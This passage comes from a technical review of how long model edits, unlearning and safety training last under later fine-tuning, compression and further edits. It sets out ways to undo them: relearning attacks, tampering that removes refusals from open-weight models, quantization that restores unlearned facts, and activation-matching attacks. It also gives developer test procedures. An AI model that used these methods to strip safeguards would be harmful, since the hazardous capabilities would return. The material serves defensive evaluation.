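The last step of the proof needs an assumption that is stronger than it looks, because κ is a share of the target's region and the step requires a share of the prompts about all other concepts. Suppose the target is horses, which overlap heavily with ponies but with none of the model's other concepts. If the model has 100 concepts besides horses and each contributes the same number of prompts, only 1% of those prompts are about ponies, so at most 1% can fall in the overlap, even if κ is 0.8. The bound is more believable for a target's close neighbors than for all other concepts.

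The second step also may not hold for a more selective edit. Wang and colleagues assume that the edit moves nearby activations by similar amounts. A pony prompt in the shared region has activations near those of some horse prompt, but not necessarily identical to them, so an edit that moved one prompt's activations much more than the other's might not be subject to the bound.

Activations can also move without damaging the model's behavior. L caps how much the output can change when activations move, but it doesn't force any change. The activations for donkeys could move a long way and the model could still produce donkeys. When Lee and colleagues distilled networks into randomly initialized ones, the new networks kept the originals' useful abilities, although their internal activations were probably very different.

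### How thirteen removal methods did

Wang and colleagues measured the damage directly. They used thirteen methods to remove dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion, one concept at a time, and had a separate model classify the resulting pictures. Indirect prompts, such as a jockey at a racetrack for horses, described the target's typical surroundings without naming it. The table gives averages for seven of the methods. The last column shows accuracy on neighboring concepts as a percentage of the original model's.

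| Method | Target absent when named | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Neighbors preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods suppressed the named target more than 90% of the time while preserving more than 80% of neighbor accuracy. TRUST came closest, suppressing the target 94.2% of the time and preserving 76.4% of neighbor accuracy. This was true both of methods that change the model's weights and of those that act only while the model generates a picture.

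The table also shows that SLD let fewer targets through than STEREO on indirect prompts and preserved more than three times as much neighbor accuracy. Both methods removed the same targets from the same model, so STEREO's extra damage was avoidable and can't be due to overlap between concepts.

Damage tended to rise with entanglement (κ). STEREO preserved 32% of neighbor accuracy when it removed castles but only 2% when it removed dogs, which had the highest κ (0.89). The trend was much weaker across five additional targets and four methods, where average preservation fell from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

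The paper also reports that STEREO moved neighbors' activations almost exactly in proportion to κ. But it estimates κ at one layer and measures the movement at another, while the theorem uses a single layer for both. At the layer where movement was measured, κ was 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats, yet removing cats moved neighbors about three times as far as removing castles did. This undermines the claim of proportionality, though it doesn't violate the theorem, which gives only a minimum.

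The theorem concerns removal that withstands rephrased prompts while the weights stay fixed. Its ε covers every prompt but not further training, so an edit that meets the bound exactly could disappear after one pass of fine-tuning or survive many. The theorem limits how selective a thorough removal can be but has no bearing on whether selective edits fade sooner.

### Entanglement in a language model

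Language models have been tested in an experiment, but no matching theorem covers them. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They kept the data and unlearning methods the same and varied how separately the models represented biology by applying selective gradient masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. This technique lets biology articles update only the weights of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer.

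They then unlearned biology from each model and compared the models at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a variant of gradient difference, the error on retained text rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the most disentangled ones. With Weight Dist Reg, Siddiqui and colleagues' method that rewards distance from the original weights, it rose only 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped.

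This is good evidence that a model's structure affects how selectively a developer can edit it. But besides reducing entanglement, the masking concentrated biology in fewer weights, which could itself have made unlearning easier. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vary entanglement alone, and they didn't try to restore the forgotten biology. Still, the result suggests that any limit set by entanglement isn't fixed, because a developer can reduce entanglement during the original training.

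### Whether models spring back

A different theorem concerns the amount of data instead of overlap. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They attribute this to pretraining using vastly more data than alignment does.

They treat a model as a program that compresses text, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. Each dataset becomes a tree of possible token sequences, and a model of limited size can capture the tree only down to a certain depth. The model compresses three datasets together: a large one, D₁, for pretraining, a small one, D₂, for alignment, and a still smaller one, D₃, for later fine-tuning. If r₁ and r₂ are normalized measures of compression for the first two datasets, the theorem states that

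dr₂/dl = Θ((|D₁|/|D₂|) · dr₁/dl), with l = |D₃|/|D₂|.

As fine-tuning data is added, compression of the alignment data changes faster than compression of the pretraining data. Up to a constant factor, the ratio of the two rates equals the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 20 million of alignment data, that ratio is 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

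The theorem is a poor guide to real fine-tuning, because it describes a model that fits all three datasets at once. A developer trains on them in sequence, and the order can matter. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows this for linear models with more parameters than data points. Two such models that trained on the same data in different orders start unlearning with different weights. With gradient ascent, the difference between them after t steps is

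Δθₜ = (I + M)ᵗΔθ₀,

where M depends on the forget set and has no negative eigenvalues. The difference therefore never shrinks, and it grows along directions that the forget set uses. This is a proved limit, but it concerns whether unlearning can match retraining, which isn't the same as whether it lasts.

The elasticity theorem also assumes that the probabilities in each tree follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. The sign of the result is a more serious problem. They define each normalized measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they interpret an increase as deterioration. The conclusion that fine-tuning harms alignment depends on the sign, though the ratio between the two rates of change doesn't.

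Their experiments are separate evidence. In one set, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. The loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when the later version was trained on the earlier one's answers, though sometimes barely (0.1719 against 0.1721). This might mean only that the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

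In another set of experiments, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models first trained on more safe or positive examples started better but declined faster and ended worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The pattern also appeared when the negative text came first and the positive text second, so it isn't specific to safety.

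Ji and colleagues conclude that the more deeply a model is aligned, the faster it rebounds. If so, more extensive training doesn't make behavior last, which is a reason to doubt that diffuse edits are durable. But their own theorem implies that a larger alignment dataset should make alignment more stable, because it reduces the ratio |D₁|/|D₂|. Perin and colleagues likewise found that a model with more safety training lost less of it during fine-tuning on mathematics. The kind of later training might explain the difference, because Ji and colleagues trained their models on the direct opposite of what they had just learned.

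### Fading without returning

Elasticity predicts that a model returns to its original behavior as an edit fades, but this often doesn't happen with edited facts. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit changed the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. Similarly, when Wen and Zhang's Windows Mobile edit faded, the model answered Intel instead of the original Microsoft.

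In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two chat models would revert to less safe behavior after further training. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 harmless examples from a general dataset, chosen for large gradients, for medium gradients, or at random. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 5.8% after training on medium-gradient examples and 18.4% after training on large-gradient ones. The large-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the aligned model.

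This fits elasticity, but simpler explanations may account for most of the effect. In the one-layer example, the damage to an edit is proportional to the error e, so examples that the model predicts badly do more harm whether or not they pull the model back toward pretraining. When Bach and colleagues checked whether large gradients pointed more toward the pretrained weights, they found modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers. They think many of these examples clash with the model's style, because they require very short answers and the model has learned to give long ones.

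### When harmless training drifts toward an edit

The nearest thing to a theorem about later training comes from Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They start from a puzzle. If safety depends on a few directions among billions, training on something unrelated should almost never touch them. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safety is approximately

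½ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's answers respond to movement in each direction. If 1,000 directions matter in a model with 8 billion weights, a random update has only about one eight-millionth of its squared length along them. Springer and colleagues prove that random updates are nearly harmless for this reason.

Real updates aren't random, and their direction changes during training. The main theorem assumes that safety depends on a small set of sharply curved directions, that the first fine-tuning steps almost entirely avoid them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path toward them. Movement along these directions then grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time, like the distance traveled by an object accelerating steadily from rest. The decline in safety grows with the square of that movement, so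 it is at least proportional to t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

The one-layer example shows a simple version of this. Training on (0, 1) does not affect the edit at first, but it begins to change the edited output once the earlier layers have shifted the key. A defense that checks only the first step would not detect this change. This is a weakness in the zero-gradient argument, and it may also affect AlphaEdit, whose protected directions come from a single snapshot of the model.

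The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues describe as structurally inevitable follows only when their conditions hold. The third condition assumes that training accelerates toward the sensitive directions, so the theorem derives the consequences of this drift but doesn't show that every model and dataset must produce it. The result also covers only early training, while the weights are close to where they started. It doesn't compare narrow edits with broad ones, so it can't show that spreading a behavior over more directions would protect it.

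### Recovery by another route

An edit can lose its effect even if later training never changes it. Glass and colleagues found that old behavior returned while their steering edits stayed in the weights. For example, suppose a model's tendency to refuse is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w = (1, 0), and a harmful request gives x = (1, 1), so the tendency is 1. A developer sets w₁ to zero, and the tendency falls to 0. Later training uses only inputs of the form (0, 1), so w₁ has no gradient and stays at zero, but the training raises w₂ to 1. The tendency on a harmful request is then 1 again, even though the edit to w₁ is intact.

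The zero-gradient argument can therefore hold for weights without holding for behavior. The same is true of Springer and colleagues' theorem, which measures movement along the directions that mattered before fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights that refusals depended on, fine-tuning could still remove the refusals.

Removed information is easier to recover if the model still holds it internally. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) separates a model into a backbone, which computes hidden activations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. It derives an upper limit on how much the output reveals about a removed fact, and a developer can make this limit very small by changing the decoder alone. It also derives a lower limit on how much information about the fact remains in the hidden activations. This lower limit depends only on the backbone and stays above zero however the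 decoder is changed.

This proves that hiding an answer at the output doesn't erase it. Erasing it may still be possible, because an edit can also change the backbone. The location of the change then matters more than its size, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that edits to fact lookup were more durable than edits to the later extraction stage.

Entanglement may also affect which routes to the knowledge remain after unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that a prompt's entanglement with other knowledge predicted what leaked after unlearning, but in opposite directions for two unlearning methods. The paper's explanation is that unlearning can either suppress the output or disrupt the route the model uses to retrieve the knowledge. If that is right, entangled knowledge isn't always harder to remove, and a general limit based on entanglement alone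 would be wrong for some methods.

### What a proof would need

Researchers have proved limits on several related properties. Under Wang and colleagues' assumptions, thoroughly removing a concept from an image model must disturb the concepts it overlaps with. In linear models, unlearning can't always match retraining. Harmless fine-tuning erodes safety at no less than a certain rate if its path curves in an unsafe direction. None of these results proves that a precise edit to a language model must fade sooner than a broad one.

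That claim is false in its most general form. In the one-layer example, an edit for the key (1, 0) is both selective and durable, because it has no effect on the input (0, 1) and plain gradient descent on (0, 1) never weakens it while the key stays fixed. A proof would therefore have to rely on a property that real language models have and this layer lacks, such as a minimum overlap between the edited key and the activations that ordinary text produces.

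It is also false that a good enough edit could withstand any later training, since even a model that never learned Korean can learn it from Korean text. For removal, a useful theorem would have to compare the training needed to restore a capability with the training needed to teach it to an oracle, a model that never learned it. The theorem would also have to specify the training data, the optimizer and the number of steps.

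A proof that precision reduces durability would also have to measure durability by what the model does, since the edited weights can stay in place while the old behavior returns. It would have to cover every edit with a given level of selectivity, not just those made by existing methods. It would also have to show which of its conditions CIR fails to meet, because CIR made unlearning both more selective and more durable than the same loss did without it.

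## Comparing edits and choosing between them

No theorem establishes how long a precise edit will last, so developers have to test it, and studies measure durability in different ways. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* uses a preservation score, the share of a steering effect that remains. Cheng and colleagues' edit flip ratio measures how many working edits later fail, and unlearning studies usually report accuracy after relearning. Nobody can rank edits across these measures because the targets, models and later training all differ.

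### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Write questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should stay the same, including close neighbors of the target.
2. Apply each method at several strengths, and compare versions that have the same initial effect and the same damage to other abilities.
3. Name the later pressure, including the data, the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps.
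4. Give the same later training to an unedited copy of the model and, for removals, to an oracle model if one exists.
5. Vary the strength of that training, from too weak to matter to strong enough to damage the model.
6. Report the edit's effect and the model's general ability as curves, over several random seeds.

*KnowledgeSmith* (2025), which treats fact editing and unlearning as two forms of one task, uses both kinds of question. Testing closely related knowledge matters because a broad test can miss local damage. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, RMU cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the WMDP questions by 48.4% of its original value, and on related academic subjects, such as virology, by 27.9%. The model still predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

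Matching is necessary because an edit that did nothing and an edit that wrecked the model can both look durable. Three methods in the same study barely changed the model, so relearning moved its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Accuracy moved about as little in the models whose general ability had collapsed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* looked for well-matched pairs by saving each model after every pass of unlearning and attacking every saved version.

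The later training should also include some examples that oppose the edit. The steering study argues that data without them wouldn't meaningfully test it. A developer whose customers will train on unrelated text should also test the edit under that kind of training, but report the two results separately.

Later training can change scores for reasons unrelated to the edit. After one model had unlearned biology by gradient ascent, relearning raised its accuracy to 69.0%, although the original model had scored only 64.0%. Recovered knowledge can't explain the extra five points. An unedited copy would show how much the training itself adds. With that copy's scores and an oracle's, a developer can calculate how much of a removed capability has returned after t steps:

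R(t) = (E(t) − O(t)) / (U(t) − O(t)),

where E, O and U are the scores of the edited model, the oracle and the unedited model. R is 0 if the edited model does no better than one that never had the capability, and 1 if it does as well as one that never lost it. For an added fact, the natural comparison is with facts from the model's original training, which Wen and Zhang used.

A single score taken at the end of training does not show how quickly an edit failed. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures the probability of the forgotten answers after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. It rescales the results so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, then averages the height of the curve over the seven intervals. A model that recovers fully at step 2 scores 0.79. One that still shows no recovery at step 32 but recovers fully by step 64 scores 0.07.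 Both have lost the edit by step 64, so a developer should publish the curve as well as the score.

### How a relearning test can mislead

The appendix to *Distance Is Not Enough* shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the training setup. The researchers took an oracle and three unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and trained each for one pass on forgotten and retained text. The table gives extraction strength, which is higher when the model has recovered more of the forgotten biographies.

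| Optimizer and learning rate | Oracle | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relearning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| AdamW, 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| Adagrad, 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| Plain SGD, 0.0001 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Adafactor, 0.0001 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.079 |

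With AdamW, RMU looks like the most durable method at the lowest learning rate and the least durable at 0.00002. Relearning with plain SGD recovered almost nothing, whichever method had been used. Adafactor badly damaged every model, lowering the oracle's utility from 0.593 to 0.297 and FRP's from 0.405 to 0.108. A developer who had tried only SGD or Adafactor could have concluded that all three methods resist relearning.

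This doesn't mean SGD is a weak attack in general, because the researchers used the same learning rate for all the optimizers. SGD usually needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW, so an attacker using SGD would raise it.

They disregard any setup in which no method's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10. That rule would also exclude a test in which every method was durable. A developer can avoid this by including a method already known to be fragile, because training that can't reverse even that method is too weak to test durability.

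Advantages found with one optimizer or learning rate often disappear with another. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* describes a method for slowing relearning by gradient descent, but it was about as vulnerable as existing methods when the researchers retrained an image generator with Adam. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), some unlearning methods delayed the relearning of hazardous biology at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of rates.

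Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, automated this kind of search on models that refuse harmful requests. They tried 40 training configurations for each pair of model and attack, and reported the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search could pick a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful. All 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses, scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack.

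### Combining edits, unlearning and compression

Systematic testing across kinds of edit goes back to *Composable Interventions for Language Models* by Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024). They tried 417 combinations of fact editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The compression methods were pruning and quantization. The researchers applied each pair of changes in both orders and measured the results in two ways. If a and b are the scores in the two orders, then for a single setting

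order-free error = 1 − max(a, b) and order sensitivity = |a − b|.

Over a range of settings, such as several levels of compression, order-free error becomes the area above the better of two curves, and order sensitivity becomes the area between them. The paper's text defines order-free error this way, but its printed formula has a minimum where the maximum should be. The reported results fit only the maximum. For LoRA edits combined with gradient ascent, the paper gives an error of 0.00 and a sensitivity of 1.00, which under the maximum means that every edit worked in one order and none in the other. The minimum would require the better order to score 2, when the highest possible score is 1.

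The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded in each order, calculated from the two measures, with the better order first. Pruning removed 25% of the weights, and quantization stored each weight in 4 bits.

| Combined with | Fine-tuned edits | MEMIT edits | LoRA edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (pruning) | 99 / 96 | 95 / 71 | 95 / 87 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 99 / 96 | 91 / 87 | 86 / 85 |
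| AWQ (quantization) | 99 / 95 | 93 / 92 | 100 / 92 |
| GPTQ (quantization) | 79 / 43 | 84 / 81 | 58 / 21 |
| RMU | 100 / 99 | 97 / 96 | 100 / 100 |
| Gradient difference | 99 / 32 | 93 / 53 | 100 / 44 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 / 0 | 48 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Heavier compression did more damage to edits, and no single order of editing and compressing was always best. Pruning before editing usually preserved more edits than pruning afterward. For quantization, editing worked better before GPTQ but after AWQ. Unlearning generally worked better before compression. With gradient difference and SparseGPT, accuracy on the WMDP questions was 28% in the better order and 50% in the worse one.

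A test of general ability would have missed much of this. Swapping the order of MEMIT and Wanda made no measurable difference to MMLU scores, but it changed the success rate of the edits by 24 points.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that editing doesn't disrupt unlearning, except with gradient ascent, but one of their results contradicts this. With LoRA edits and gradient difference, WMDP accuracy was 30% or 54%, depending on whether editing or unlearning came first. Fifty edits to unrelated facts had apparently either restored much of the hazardous knowledge or kept gradient difference from removing it. RMU combined well with every editor, yet relearning reverses it easily, so an edit that withstands one later change to the model may still fail under another.

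### Removed facts that come back

In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (July 2026), Schessl tested whether erased facts stay erased as a developer keeps editing the model. The study used AI Engram, a method that calculates which part of each weight matrix encodes a concept and subtracts that part. Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower's location from three models, then the Colosseum's, then the fact that the pancreas produces insulin.

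The measure was the loss on the correct answer, the negative logarithm of its probability. In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss for the Eiffel Tower was 0.05 at first and 8.91 after the erasure. It fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum edit and 4.85 after the insulin edit. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss started at 0.09 and later fell from 13.20 to 9.88. It hardly changed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where the correct answer had a low probability even before the erasure.

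The erased fact returned only partially. In Qwen2, these losses correspond to probabilities of about 95% originally, 0.01% after the erasure and 0.8% at the end. Most of that recovery followed the edit to the Colosseum, another landmark, so the later edits were not all unrelated. In Qwen3, the final loss of 9.88 is still not far below the 11.9 that a model would get by giving all of its roughly 150,000 tokens equal probability. The erasure may simply have been stronger than needed and then weakened. The study also covers only six facts, one edit strength and very small models, with no repeated runs.

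The order of the edits mattered here too. After the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre were erased from Qwen3, its loss on the Colosseum, which neither edit targeted, was 0.85 with one order and 6.50 with the other.

The result was more reassuring in a larger model. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting remained stable while researchers removed five subjects one after another from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Either the editing method or the size of the model could explain the difference. Checking old removals after each new edit takes so little effort that a developer can do it without first knowing which explanation is right.

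Removed facts can also resurface without further training. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark, tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Some questions tested a fact indirectly, for instance by asking on which continent a person held citizenship after the model had unlearned the country. The researchers also tried to recover facts by sampling varied answers, repeating key words and quantizing the model. When tested with direct questions, quantization alone restored 85.7% of the facts that gradient ascent had suppressed in Llama 3.1 8B.

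None of the six methods combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and preserved reasoning. On Llama, at most 12.9% of the forgotten answers came back after PALU, but the model's reasoning score halved. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score, but up to 76.3% of the forgotten answers came back. The paper also reports 93.0% forgetting for PALU, which is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by question type, where PALU's highest score on Llama is 80.6%.

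Qian and colleagues call the pattern an "impossible triangle", but testing six methods can't show that every possible method must fit it. They didn't test UNDO, CIR or MCU, and none of their recovery attempts used fine-tuning.

### Choosing an edit

A developer who controls all later training can often avoid the durability problem by editing last and repeating the edit after each update. Durability matters much more when other people will train the model. The table lists suggested starting points for common situations.

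| Situation | Option to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model and may want to undo the change | Steering at run time for behavior, or an external memory for facts | Side effects, or corrections applied to the wrong questions |
| Many facts need correcting and no training will follow | MEMIT or AlphaEdit, in a single batch | Damage to neighboring facts |
| Corrected facts must survive the developer's own fine-tuning | Editing afterward, or freezing the edited layer and all layers below it | Freezing limits what the model can learn |
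| Others will train the weights, and the developer must remove a capability with little damage | CIR with MCU or SAM | Recovery under long or well-tuned attacks |
| The same, but the developer can afford training on the scale of pretraining | UNDO, or retraining on filtered data | Cost, and lost ability if repair is too short |
| Good behavior must extend to new situations | Broad training on traits or reasons | Little evidence that it survives harmful fine-tuning |

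Compute and data requirements often determine the choice between the two ways of removing a capability. At its strongest setting, UNDO used 60–80% of the compute of retraining, while two matched versions of CIR took 208 training steps with MCU and 96 without it. UNDO also needs a large supply of unlabeled text like the pretraining data, whereas CIR needs only a forget set and some ordinary text on nearby subjects.

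Legal thresholds are a poor guide to how much testing an edit needs. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, discuss European Union guidelines that use one-third of a model's training compute as a threshold for modifications, but fact editing and steering can change behavior substantially with almost no compute. The taxonomy sorts 48 techniques by properties such as the data they need, how long their effects last and how much of the model they change. It would be sensible to record these properties for each edit.

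### A worked case

Suppose a company is about to release the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and must first remove detailed knowledge of how to attack one type of industrial controller. Customers will fine-tune the model on their own documents, and many will compress it. The company can't afford another pretraining run and will accept a loss of at most one point on MMLU.

Steering at run time won't work because customers would receive the unsteered weights. Training the model to refuse would leave the knowledge in place, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that somebody would soon remove the refusals. Fact editing is better suited to replacing a list of answers than to removing a body of knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also cites evidence that content deleted with ROME and MEMIT remained accessible in the model's activations and through rephrased questions.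 UNDO would take too much compute.

That leaves unlearning methods that need less compute. RMU on its own does too much damage and is too easy to reverse. CIR with either SAM or MCU is more promising, but of these two combinations, only CIR with MCU has been tested against an attacker who also holds the original model. The attacker trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations. Under this attack, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 25.8% to 28.7% with CIR and MCU, and from 19.1% to 35.8% with CIR alone. Results also vary between models. Under ordinary relearning, accuracy with CIR and MCU rose from 22.4% to 24.3% in Gemma 2 9B and from 29.0% to 36.4% in Qwen3-8B.

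The company chooses CIR with MCU, keeps CIR with SAM as an alternative, and decides never to publish the unedited weights. It then fine-tunes the edited model and an unedited copy on typical customer documents. As a harsher test, it runs Deeb and Roger's attack on both, with several optimizers and learning rates. It has no oracle, so it measures how well the unedited model learns comparable facts published after that model's training cutoff.

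Suppose training on customer documents restores almost none of what the edit removed. Under the harshest training that leaves general ability intact, the edited model scores 34%, the unedited copy 60% and the substitute for the oracle 28%. The share restored is (34 − 28)/(60 − 28), or 19%. The company had set a limit of 25% before testing, so the edit passes.

But quantizing the edited model to 4 bits raises its accuracy to 46% without any training. Precise edits can be vulnerable to this because they may change weights so little that the old and new values round to the same number. The company strengthens the edit until the 4-bit version also passes, which brings the loss on MMLU to 0.8 points, and releases that version.

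The company can now tell customers that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to restore the knowledge, but it can't promise the same if somebody trains the model on new material describing these attacks. If that risk is unacceptable, the company should keep the weights private.

### What to test again after each change

After every later change to the model, developers should retest all earlier edits as well as the latest one. The tests should measure behavior, because an edit can stay in the weights after it stops affecting what the model does.

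- **Fine-tuning:** test each edit with plain, reworded and indirect questions, and check refusals even if the training data was harmless.
- **Another edit:** test earlier corrections and removals, and some facts that neither edit targeted.
- **Compression:** test every level of pruning or quantization that people will use.
- **A new base model:** recalculate steering directions, keys and lists of important weights, then treat the edit as new.

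Relearning tests take longer, so a developer might reserve them for versions whose weights will leave the company.

### Comparisons still missing

No published test appears to apply fact editing, unlearning, steering and safety training to the same target in the same model, match them on initial effect and damage, and then apply the same fine-tuning. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it runs the same search for side effects on ten ROME edits, an unlearned model and a model trained on reasoning examples. But each case starts from a different Llama model, and the study measures damage, not durability.

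Some narrower comparisons also seem to be missing. One would test UNDO against CIR with MCU on the same model with the same compute. Another would compare a steering edit written into the weights with ordinary fine-tuning that produces the same behavior. A third would compare AlphaEdit and MEMIT starting from equal success rates, because in existing tests one starts well ahead of the other.

To compare all four kinds of edit, researchers would need a target behavior that each can plausibly produce, such as no longer naming the maker of one product. They would also need to agree on what counts as success, since a wrong answer, a refusal and real ignorance can all look the same on a multiple-choice test.
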